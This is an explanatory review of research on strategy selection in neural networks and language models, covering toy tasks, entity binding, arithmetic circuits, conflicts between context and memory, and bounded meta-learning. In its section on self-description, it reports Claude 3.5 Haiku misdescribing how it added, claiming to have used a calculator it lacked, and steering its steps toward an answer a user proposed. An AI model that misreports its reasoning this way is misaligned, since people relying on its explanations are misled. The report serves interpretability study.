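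At a given point in training, the weights in these averages, set by σ(η), are also the same for every sequence, whereas a network that chose at run time would adjust them to each one. After seeing the earlier sequence of 60 reds in 100 balls, for example, someone who began by thinking a training urn and a new urn equally likely would favour a new urn by about 8,500 to 1, because both training urns are very unlikely to produce 60 reds. They would then use the generalising predictor for that sequence.

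Park and colleagues' networks don't seem to have switched to inference whenever a chain was unfamiliar. If they had, they should have done better on new chains than the weights fitted on familiar ones implied, but those weights also predicted how well the networks did on new chains. The comparison used average performance, so it could have missed small adjustments. But the large shifts between strategies in these experiments evidently came from selection during training.

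### Strategies that share a circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what changes inside a network during such a shift. They trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labeled characters followed by an unlabeled third. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the matching character's label from the prompt (in-context learning) or recall the label from its weights (in-weights learning).

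In-context learning appeared first but later faded, and a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call "context-constrained in-weights learning" replaced it. The final networks used their weights to recognise which label belonged to the character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

The experiment distinguished the two strategies by swapping the labels in the prompt. Suppose training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25. If a prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks about X, in-context learning gives 25 and the hybrid gives 24. During training, the networks moved from the in-context answer to the hybrid answer. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

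The two strategies share their second layer, where attention heads pick out a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. They differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first-layer heads attend to the previous token, so the position of each label also carries information about the character before it. The second layer can then find the label whose character matches the new one. For the hybrid, the first-layer heads attend to the current token, and the second layer finds the label that was paired with the new character during training.

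Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping layers between copies of a network saved at different points in training. For copies saved after the initial learning phase, substituting the second layer from the end of training changed their behaviour little. Later copies given an earlier first layer still used the earlier strategy.

The strategies compete because the same first-layer heads have to serve one or the other. They also help each other through the shared second layer. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, networks learned very slowly. A network given the final second layer from an ordinary run learned quickly. In-context learning thus emerged more easily when another strategy could also work.

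That second layer might have kept something from the period when the ordinary network used in-context learning. To check, the researchers took second layers from a network trained on prompts that only the hybrid could solve. These also helped, but only when taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier layers had presumably not formed yet, and later ones had become too specialised. Once the hybrid had fully formed, switching the network back to ordinary prompts did not make in-context learning appear.

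A small mathematical model reproduces this pattern. It trains four vectors a, b, c and d to minimise

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + κ‖a⊗d‖²,

where stars mark the correct values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all its parts are right. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the hybrid needs d, b and c. Because the two errors are multiplied, learning either strategy lowers the loss, but μ makes in-context learning slightly imperfect. The last term penalises a network for keeping both a and d. Singh and colleagues gave d eight times as many entries as a, which makes it slower to learn. In simulations, a first grew and then shrank back to zero as d caught up.

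In the model, the faster strategy should win permanently if μ is zero, which suggests a way to make in-context learning last. In the original task, in-context learning was at a disadvantage because the matching character in the prompt was a different drawing of the same class. When the researchers used the same drawing, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer either. A fairly small change to the data can therefore prevent transience.

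In these results, one strategy appears early partly because the network is already building a component for another strategy. The trade-off between loss and complexity leaves out this cause. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, a strategy appears early because it is simple.

### Sudden switches

Gradual training can also produce abrupt changes of strategy. *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 people with 99 tiny networks on a task with moving, coloured dots. Both had to learn from feedback which of two responses was correct. At first only the direction of motion predicted the correct response, and it was often hard to see. Later, without any announcement, colour also began to predict it.

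The network's response is

sign(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise),

where x_m and x_c are the motion and colour inputs. Each input has an ordinary weight w and a second multiplier g, which the authors call a gate. These gates don't depend on the input, so they aren't selectors. Training minimises the squared error plus λ(|g_m| + |g_c|), which is the lasso's penalty applied to the gates.

While colour is useless, the penalty keeps its gate near zero, but nothing penalises its weight. Löwe and colleagues added random noise to every update, so some networks drifted towards a large colour weight that had no effect on behaviour. They call this "silent knowledge".

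The update rule shows why it matters. Once colour is informative, its gate tends to grow only if

w_c × x_c × (gap between the correct output and the current one) > λ.

Löwe and colleagues set x_c to about 0.22 and λ to 0.07. If motion already closes half of a gap of 1, the gate opens only when the colour weight, w_c, is above 0.64. Networks that later made a sudden switch had an average colour weight of 1.2 when colour became useful, compared with 0.4 for the others. After the gate opens, growth accelerates because the gate and the weight each receive updates proportional to the other.

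Several interventions support this explanation. Networks switched suddenly only when there was noise in the updates, and with enough noise all of them did. When Löwe and colleagues gave new networks the average weights of those that had switched, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. A larger λ made switches rarer and later. Networks with a ridge-style penalty or none at all did not show the same mixture of early, late and absent switches, but they did better on the task because they began to use colour sooner.

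Löwe and colleagues counted a switch as sudden if accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than in any control run, where colour never became useful. Of the 99 people, 49 switched suddenly, after an average of 130 trials. Of the 99 networks, 46 did, after an average of 175. The number of networks that switch depends on λ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily, so the similar counts may partly reflect that choice. The researchers also matched each network to one person's accuracy on the motion task, but networks matched to people who switched were no more likely to switch than the others. When they used larger networks with a hidden layer, only 18 of 99 switched. The experiment shows that sudden switches don't require a special mechanism for insight, but it is weak evidence about how people have insights.

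### Building in a router

Instead of hoping that training will produce a selector, engineers can build one. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) combined several small "expert" networks with a gating network that reads the input and gives each expert a weight pᵢ. If y is the correct answer and oᵢ is expert i's output, two natural ways to measure the error are

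Blended: (y − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ)²

Competitive: Σᵢ pᵢ(y − oᵢ)².

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 14 and 6. The blended error is zero because the average is correct, so training changes neither expert. The competitive error is 16 because each expert's own squared error is 16. Reducing it pushes each expert to produce the correct answer by itself and the gating network to favour whichever expert comes closer. Jacobs and colleagues used a variant of the competitive error for this reason. The same architecture can therefore learn to blend or to select, depending on which error training minimises.

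A network with a router can still divide the work poorly among its modules. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) used data generated from known rules to compare ordinary modular networks with ones whose modules were each assigned a rule in advance. The networks with assigned modules did better, but ordinary training often failed to produce that arrangement.

Designers of large language models with experts usually add a penalty for using the experts unevenly, since the router may otherwise use only a few of them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that training systems often calculate this penalty over only a few sequences at a time. The penalty then pushes the router to spread a single passage of computer code over all the experts, which discourages any of them from specialising in code. Calculating the penalty over much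 larger batches improved both performance and specialisation.

Specialising in a subject is different from specialising in a strategy, since one expert could apply the same procedure to code that another applies to French. On RouteBench, Zhang and Ma's experts matched the solvers only partly. A built-in router selects between experts, but the experts need not correspond to strategies that a person would recognise.

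### What makes a choice depend on the input

Training tends to keep several strategies when each outperforms the others on some training problems by enough to justify its complexity. The mixture of sparse and dense rules met this condition because no single familiar method does well on both. Singh and colleagues' task did not meet it because either strategy could answer every prompt, so nothing stopped one from taking over the other's components. The network also needs enough capacity to hold the strategies at once.

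For a network to learn to use different strategies on different inputs, the inputs must contain evidence of which strategy suits them, and training must penalise the wrong choice. The urn task doesn't meet the second condition, because a network that only ever sees two urns is not penalised for treating every sequence as if it came from one of them. If half of the training sequences came from new urns, the best predictor would have to weight the two strategies differently depending on the sequence, and would rely almost entirely on the generalising strategy after seeing 60 reds in 100 balls. Deora and colleagues' experiments with Markov chains fit this explanation, since transformers adapted to simpler chains only if their training had included some.

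The training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so a selector and a pair of coexisting circuits have the same loss if they give the same answers. Which of them a network learns presumably depends on which is easier to reach from the circuits it already has.

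## Do large language models use different mechanisms for the same task?

Researchers who train small networks choose the training problems, so they know in advance which strategies to look for. Large language models learn from vast collections of text, and nobody knows which strategies they will acquire. Researchers therefore usually pick a simple task the models already perform well and try to work out how the models do it.

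### Three ways to find out who loves pie

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to connect each person with a food and then use that connection, a task called entity binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models use three mechanisms for this. The positional mechanism, previously the usual explanation, uses "pie" to locate the second clause and retrieves the person mentioned there. The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" itself to retrieve the person paired with it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer, "Ann".

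Models need the pointer because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the token for "pie" can take on a label that links it to Ann, so a model can answer "What does Ann love?" by looking for a token with that label. But the token for "Ann" can't take on a label for "pie", so the same method fails for "Who loves pie?". Instead, the token for "Ann" produces a pointer to itself, which the token for "pie" picks up when the model reads the clause. When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Ann".

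All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching between two prompts. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The donor prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream at the donor prompt's last token, taken from the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, into the run on the original prompt at that same layer.

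| What the copied state supplies | Matching clause in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A position (second clause) | Joe loves jam | jam |
| The word from the question (Ann) | Ann loves ale | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tim loves tea | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have copied the donor's finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers used a donor in which Ann loves cod, a word missing from the original prompt. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The state at the usual layer therefore seems to have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

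Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on two binding tasks. They tested two of these models on all ten of their tasks, which included questions about who played which music on which instrument. The results were similar across models and tasks. With twenty clauses, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from clauses close to the one that position indicated, which suggests that the positional signal blurs rather than disappears.

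Earlier studies mostly used two or three clauses, where finding an item by its position works well. In longer lists, position becomes less precise, and the mechanism that compensates depends on word order within the clause. Models rely mainly on the pointer if the requested item comes first in its clause, on the word from the question if it comes last, and on both if it comes in between.

### A choice or a sum?

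It would be natural to conclude that the models switch to another mechanism when position is unreliable. But the formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted to their results works without a switch. It gives the item in clause i the score

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R],

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses indicated by position, word and pointer. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

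In this formula, the weight of the lexical mechanism depends only on which clause it indicates, not on how reliable position is. Position has less influence in the middle because its bell curve is wider there, and a wider curve has a lower peak. For example, suppose position adds 6 to the score of the clause it indicates, and the lexical mechanism adds 4 to the score of another. The first clause is then about 7 times as likely as the second, since e² ≈ 7.4. If the curve becomes three times as wide, position adds only 2 to the first clause. The lexical mechanism still adds 4 to the second, which is now about 7 times as likely as the first.

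The formula has 44 adjustable numbers when there are twenty clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted it to some of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, then compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on others. Their measure of agreement is 1 if two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. These are the results for the 2-billion-weight Gemma model on the music task:

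| Version of the formula | Requested item first in its clause | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with no blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined formula's average of 95% is impressive, especially since the old view (position with no blur) does worse than treating every clause as equally likely. The formula fits this well without including interactions between the mechanisms, so those interactions can't explain much of the average behaviour. They do occur, however. For instance, when the word indicated a clause near the positional one, the word's contribution grew and position's shrank. When the word indicated a clause near the pointer's,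 the pointer suppressed the word's contribution.

However, the 95% describes distributions that are each averaged over 150 patched runs, and this averaging could hide a switch between mechanisms from one run to the next.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the model blends the outputs of mechanisms that run in parallel, rather than choosing between them. When the copied word or pointer referred to something absent from the original prompt, the model relied on position alone, and its errors were scattered around the right clause. We would expect the same behaviour if the model added the mechanisms' outputs together and one of them was missing. There is also little reason to expect training to produce a way of choosing between the mechanisms, since they agree on ordinary prompts.

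The missing experiment is to blur the positional signal for a single clause, leave the word and pointer signals unchanged, and record each run separately. If the other two mechanisms then contributed more, something in the model would have to be responding to how reliable the positional signal is. If their contributions stayed the same, simply adding the three signals together would be enough to explain the model's behavior.

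Long prompts provide a natural version of this test, although they change several things at once. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. The lexical mechanism weakened and position gained some influence, even though the positional signal had become more blurred. Almost no positional information remained for clauses in the first half of the list, except the first. We would not expect a selector that favours the more reliable mechanism to give position more influence as its signal deteriorates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the weaker lexical mechanism and the greater reliance on a blurred positional signal may together help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

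### A shared signal that does not decide

An internal variable that a model uses for several questions does not necessarily determine its answers. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) gave GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two people. All three models had a component in their middle layers that reflected whether the two colours were the same. Depending on the model, 82% to 94% of this signal was the same whichever person the question named, and much of it carried over to new names.

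Strengthening the signal affected the answer, but not in a consistent direction. In Qwen, adding one fixed vector in proportion to the signal increased the preference for the correct colour on one set of prompts and reduced it on another set with different answer words. In Llama, strengthening the signal on the original prompts had opposite effects along different paths through the network. Paths through selected late attention layers but not the selected MLPs reduced the preference for the correct colour, and paths through both offset about half of that reduction.

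Shu attributes this to how later layers respond to the signal. A small change to the signal affects which fact the model selects only because these layers' sensitivity to it depends on the question and the colours. The signal is therefore shared background information, and the choice depends on how the later layers use it.

These changes in the difference between the models' scores were only a few thousandths of a unit, and the work is a single-author preprint. Still, to support a claim about a selector, an experimenter who patches a variable on one kind of prompt should also test it with different answer words, because its effect may reverse.

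### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 (in two sizes), Pythia and GPT-J do arithmetic in a way that falls between memorising the answers and following a general method, such as adding digits and carrying.

The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =". These models represent each number, up to some limit, as one token, so the input does not split it into digits. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the model build up the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were needed to keep faithfulness high.

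Most of these neurons follow narrow rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One neuron becomes active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, a second raises those between 140 and 160, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets a higher score from all three. The model can therefore find the answer even though no single rule identifies it.

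An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to types of rule that the researchers had defined by looking at examples. Disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy, which started at about 95%, by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When the researchers chose the neurons separately for each problem, disabling 25 per layer brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less. So different problems depend on different sets of neurons, and the rules predict which ones.

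The models' mistakes also fit this account. Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower on problems that the model got wrong than on those it got right. More neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, contrary to their first suspicion that too few rules did. If the model had failed by choosing the wrong method, its neurons would presumably have supported the answer that method gives.

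In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a similar division of labour when they traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, and a component in it acts as a small lookup table that maps a 6 and a 9 to an answer ending in 5. Combining the paths gives the correct sum, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

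These paths are two parts of one procedure rather than alternative strategies, because neither gives an answer without the other. A single heuristic neuron in Llama is also only part of a procedure. If each neuron's rule counts as a strategy, the evidence favours coexisting circuits, each with its own trigger, whose contributions add up as those of the several copies do in the Pizza networks. If only a procedure that produces a whole answer counts, the evidence is equally consistent with one fixed strategy for each operation.

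The model has more room to choose when to use its addition circuit. The same lookup component was active when Claude predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and when it predicted the year of a journal article from the volume number. In the journal example, replacing the component for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the components that compute 4 + 5 support 9 as the answer and also pass it on to the multiplication. Components that represent the type of expression help determine which use prevails. Some variable of this kind might be a selector, but the researchers traced only individual examples and leave the question of how the model recognises when to add to future work.

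An experiment on strategy choice would need problems that a model could solve in two ways, each sufficient on its own. A model might recall 25 + 25 from memory but work out 226 + 68 by combining narrow rules. Researchers could disable the rules, see which sums the model still gets right, and then search for an internal state that predicts which sums those are. Patching that state would show whether it controls which method the model uses or only reflects how familiar the sum is.

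### The method a model describes

Asking a model how it solved a problem may not reveal the strategy it used. After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the Anthropic researchers asked how it got the result. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the computation behind the answer, they found the same parallel paths as before and no sign of the school method.

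This is probably because the model learned the two abilities separately. It learned to add because that improved its predictions, and it learned to explain addition from text by people describing the usual method. Its explanation does not have to draw on the circuit that did the addition, so it is better evidence of how people explain addition than of what the model computed.

Steps that a model writes before its answer can be more informative than steps it writes afterward, but they are not always reliable either. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that Claude computed the root of 64, as its steps indicated. When a problem required the cosine of 23423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. In a third case, the user proposed an answer, and Claude chose an intermediate value that would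 lead to it. These are single examples and don't show how common each case is.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

Language models can often get a fact from either the prompt or what they learned in training. The previous experiments on label learning showed how these two sources can compete during training. In a trained model, a prompt that contradicts what the model learned is a better test for a selector than ordinary binding or arithmetic, because the two sources give different answers.

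In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts in which copying a word conflicts with recalling a fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which word the model produces by raising or lowering the score of the copied word, while the score of the recalled word hardly changes.

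That pattern resembles the two-trigger toy network more than the gated one, where weakening one strategy strengthened the other. Here, reducing the copied word's score makes the recalled word more likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. The original finding is therefore better evidence for coexisting circuits.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original study's main results in GPT-2 and Pythia, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, one head contributed heavily to the copied word, while several supported the recalled word. The original dataset was supposed to contain only facts the model knew, but GPT-2 gave the correct fact as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 test prompts, so they had to filter the data again before running the tests.

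When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence in the prompt with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the copied word's score fell markedly. This suggests that some of the model's apparent reliance on the prompt was only a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. Changing the attention of the heads that Ortu and colleagues identified was also ineffective for subjects rare in the original data.

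According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when both the prompt and the model's learned knowledge are active, which one the model follows depends mainly on how firmly it learned the fact. Across five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the prompt by 31–40%. If the odds were 4 to 1, a 35% reduction would make them 2.6 to 1, lowering the probability of following the prompt from 80% to about 72%. In Llama, 85% of answers followed the prompt for the least certain facts, compared with 54% for the most certain.

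A gradual change of this kind would be expected if each source added its own support and the stronger one determined the answer. But a selector that responded to certainty could also produce it, particularly if its threshold varied between questions. Studies of individual components don't settle which explanation is right. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that internal activity can predict which source a model uses, and that disabling certain neurons that suppress copying changes the model's behaviour in conflicts. Yet *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which attention heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory could exchange roles after a slight change in the conflict. The combined effect of several interventions also differed from the sum of their separate effects. A head whose role changes is unlikely to be the selector, though it might carry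 out a decision made elsewhere in the model.

### A knob between the prompt and memory

The best evidence for a selector in this task comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and an instruction either to ignore the context, which makes Paris the correct answer, or to use only the context, which makes it London. After training on this task, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma solved it with 85–95% accuracy.

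To find the layers involved, the researchers then patched between prompts that differed only in the instruction. In each model, they found one direction in a single layer that encoded whether the model was following the prompt or its memory. Moving the model's state along this direction could switch the answer. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without the extra training, even on prompts with no instruction about which source to use, so training on this task can't have created it from scratch.

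As the toy networks showed, a patch might transfer the donor's answer rather than its choice of source. This is a concern when the donor prompt is about the same city, because its state may already contain "Paris". But Minder and colleagues' knob is a position along one direction, and a single number can hardly specify the answer to every possible question. The knob is therefore much more likely to carry a choice between sources, which meets most of the definition of a selector.

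It is still unclear whether the knob alone determines which source the model uses or is one of several influences. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes other ways to shift the balance, including interventions on attention heads and on features extracted from the model's internal states, and reports that it is easier to make a model copy than to make it recall. This asymmetry is compatible with a single control, but it would be natural if copying and recall had partly separate controls.

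For a sharper test, researchers could hold the knob at one value on prompts without an instruction and compare well-known facts with obscure ones. If certainty affects the answer by moving the knob, its effect should disappear when the knob can't move. If well-known facts instead add more support to the recalled answer, models should still follow the prompt less often for those facts. Researchers could also record both answers' scores while turning the knob to see whether it raises one and lowers the other, or changes only one.

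## Can a network weigh what a strategy costs against what it gains?

Most of the experiments so far compared strategies only by the quality of their answers. A strategy can also be better because it takes less time or memory, even if its answers are slightly worse.

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, proposed that people take this into account. In their model, a person uses features of a problem to predict how well each strategy would do and how long it would take, then uses the strategy with the highest expected value:

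value(s, x) = (expected reward from strategy s on problem x) − c × (expected time that s takes on x),

where c is the cost of a unit of time. This is Rice's mapping from features to algorithms, with running time included in the measure of performance.

Suppose a correct decision earns 100 points. A quick strategy takes 2 seconds and is right 70% of the time, and a careful one takes 10 seconds and is right 85% of the time. If 1 point is deducted per second, the quick strategy scores 70 − 2 = 68 points on average and the careful one scores 85 − 10 = 75. If 3 points are deducted per second, they score 64 and 55, so the quick strategy is better. The two score equally at 1.875 points per second, because the careful strategy's 15 extra points then equal the deduction for its 8 extra seconds.

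The features of the problem can also change which strategy is better. If the quick strategy looks at a single attribute, and that attribute matters far more than the others, it might be right 82% of the time. With a time penalty of 1 point per second, it is then worth 80 points and beats the careful strategy, even though the penalty is no higher than before.

The predictions have to come from experience. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes the model as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees some features, picks one option, and finds out only how well that option did. A learner that always uses the quick strategy never finds out how accurate the careful one would have been, so it has to try both.

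A network built this way would have a selector by design, because it would compare the strategies' predicted values and run the one with the highest value. But its designer would have to list the strategies in advance and might leave out the best one.

### Strategies that emerge from a limit on bits

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) let strategies emerge from training. They trained recurrent networks on many small decision problems while penalizing the number of bits needed to describe the network, then looked at how the networks made decisions.

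In each problem, the network receives two options with four numerical attributes each and predicts which option scores higher on a hidden criterion. The criterion is a weighted sum of the attributes plus noise. The weights stay the same for ten decisions, with feedback after each, and then change. The network estimates the weights from the feedback, and a fixed formula multiplies them by the differences between the two options' attributes and sums the results to make the prediction.

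Training minimises

(average prediction error) + β × KL(q(Θ) ‖ p(Θ)),

where Θ stands for the network's own weights. The distribution q describes the values that training settles on, and p is a prior that favours zeros. The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p, which corresponds to the number of bits needed to specify the network. When β is zero, there is no limit, and the network comes close to the Bayes predictor. When β is larger, a connection survives only if it improves the predictions by enough to pay for its bits.

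Psychologists have proposed two simple strategies for such decisions. One relies on a single attribute, which amounts to weights such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The other weights all attributes equally, as in (1, 1, 1, 1). Binz and colleagues told them apart with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With four attributes, it is 0 if all the weights are equal and 0.75 if only one is nonzero.

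The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the attributes always appeared in order of importance, but each could count for or against an option. In the second, the order was random, but higher values always counted in an option's favour. In the third, the order was random and each attribute could count for or against an option. With a penalty of β = 0.01, the network relied on one attribute in the first condition and weighted the attributes equally in the second. In the third, its coefficients covered the whole range, so it combined the attributes with different weights in different problems. Networks without the penalty leaned towards the same simple strategies at first, but often moved to more complex weightings as they received more feedback.

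A short calculation shows why the information matters so much. The table gives the average share of the variation in the correct weighted sum that each simple strategy can capture, if the attribute weights come from a bell curve and the attributes are uncorrelated. (In the experiment they were partly correlated.)

| Available information | One attribute | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 62% | 25% |
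| Directions | 25% | 73% |
| Neither | 25% | 25% |

With the ranking, the network can capture 62% by learning only whether the top attribute counts for or against an option. With the directions, it can capture 73% before it receives any feedback. In both cases, estimating four weights adds a fairly small gain, which may not justify the extra bits. With neither, both simple strategies do badly, and a more complex network is worth the extra bits.

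### The comparison with people

Binz and colleagues gave students the same problems, presented as contests between aliens on an unknown planet. Each student completed 30 problems, each with ten decisions.

| What the students knew | Students | Average accuracy | Best-fitting model for most students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 28 | 68% | One attribute (23 students) |
| Directions | 24 | 74% | Equal weights (all 24) |
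| Neither, with only two attributes | 27 | 72% | Bounded network (22 students) |

The results closely match the networks' behaviour. Earlier studies had rarely found people using such simple strategies when information was free. Students whose choices fitted a larger β also tended to decide faster. Because β limits how much a network can store, not how long it takes, this finding links storage limits to decision time, at least loosely.

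The comparison has some weaknesses. In the first two studies, the researchers left the bounded network out of the student-by-student comparison because its predictions overlapped with those of the simple strategy. The main alternative that weighted every attribute separately was a Bayesian model that ignored the ranking and the directions, which may explain some of the simple strategies' advantage. The third study used two attributes because many students did little better than chance with four.

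Still, this is the most direct case of strategy depending on the available information. The decisions have the same form in every condition, but the two simple strategies appear where the information makes them efficient.

### Why this is not yet a choice at run time

The networks themselves didn't choose between strategies at run time. Binz and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition, as they point out when comparing their work with Lieder and Griffiths's model. When the attributes were ranked, the most important one always came first in the training problems, so training could build in a reliance on it. The network never received the ranking as an input. Given a problem with the attributes in random order, it would presumably still rely on the first one.

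Costs were also weighed during training, since the penalty affects which network training produces and the finished network does the same arithmetic for every decision. In Oh and Gobet's terms, this is meta-learning, which improves learning across tasks, rather than metareasoning, which allocates effort within a task.

The students seem to have picked a suitable strategy from a description of the situation, which the networks couldn't do. They had read in the instructions what they would know about the attributes, and their accuracy didn't improve from the first problems to the last.

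Binz and colleagues suggest giving a network the same ability by setting its initial state according to features of the environment. Researchers could then train one network on all three conditions, with a cue identifying each one. If it learned to use different strategies, they could copy the state produced by the "ranking" cue into a run with the "directions" cue and see whether the network began to rely on one attribute. Even if it did, the network might be adjusting one procedure rather than choosing between separate ones, because both simple strategies are settings of the same weighted sum.

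The earlier *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019) varied the penalty instead of the information. Networks chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Under a strong penalty, they mostly took the option that had paid better so far, and under weaker penalties they explored in more sophisticated ways. For 42 of the 44 people who had done the task, this family of networks fitted their choices better than a rule that always prefers the option with the higher estimated payoff, and different penalties fitted different people. Here too, each penalty had its own networks, so the results show how a penalty can shape the strategy that training produces.

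### A test without the limit

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) returned to these decisions with more realistic training data. For each condition, they asked a language model to invent about 7,000 decision problems and trained a network on them, without a limit on bits. On Binz and colleagues' problems, the networks' average Gini coefficients after ten decisions were 0.34 with the ranking, 0.07 with the directions and 0.18 with neither.

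Jagadish and colleagues conclude that the networks used the same strategies as people. That seems right for the directions, but the coefficient of 0.34 is less than half of the maximum of 0.75. Attribute weights in the ratio 4:2:1:1 would give 0.31, and the weights that generated the problems have a similar average coefficient. A network that estimated all four weights well could therefore score about as high as this one. The information alone seems to push a network towards a simple strategy, but the limit on bits probably matters in making it ignore three of the four attributes.

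The new networks also predicted people's choices better than the alternatives, which included both simple strategies and a network trained on hand-designed problems. This comparison used only data from people who had neither kind of information, so it doesn't test whether the limit is needed to explain the people who relied on one attribute.

### A default and a network that overrides it

In the next model, both strategies exist in one system. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, wanted to explain why people seem to have both habits and a slower, more deliberate form of control. Their agent consists of two recurrent networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. The default network proposes probabilities for each action, and the control network can revise them before the agent acts. Training maximises

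(expected reward) − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where π₀ is the default network's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π is the control network's. L(π₀) is the number of bits needed to describe the default network, as in Binz and colleagues' penalty. L(π | π₀) measures how far the control network departs from the default, using the KL divergence between their action probabilities.

For example, suppose the default network assigns a probability of 90% to the response "red" and 10% to "blue". If the control network assigns 95% to "red", the divergence is only about 0.02. If it assigns 95% to "blue", the divergence is about 2.0. Overriding the default is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by about 2λ or more.

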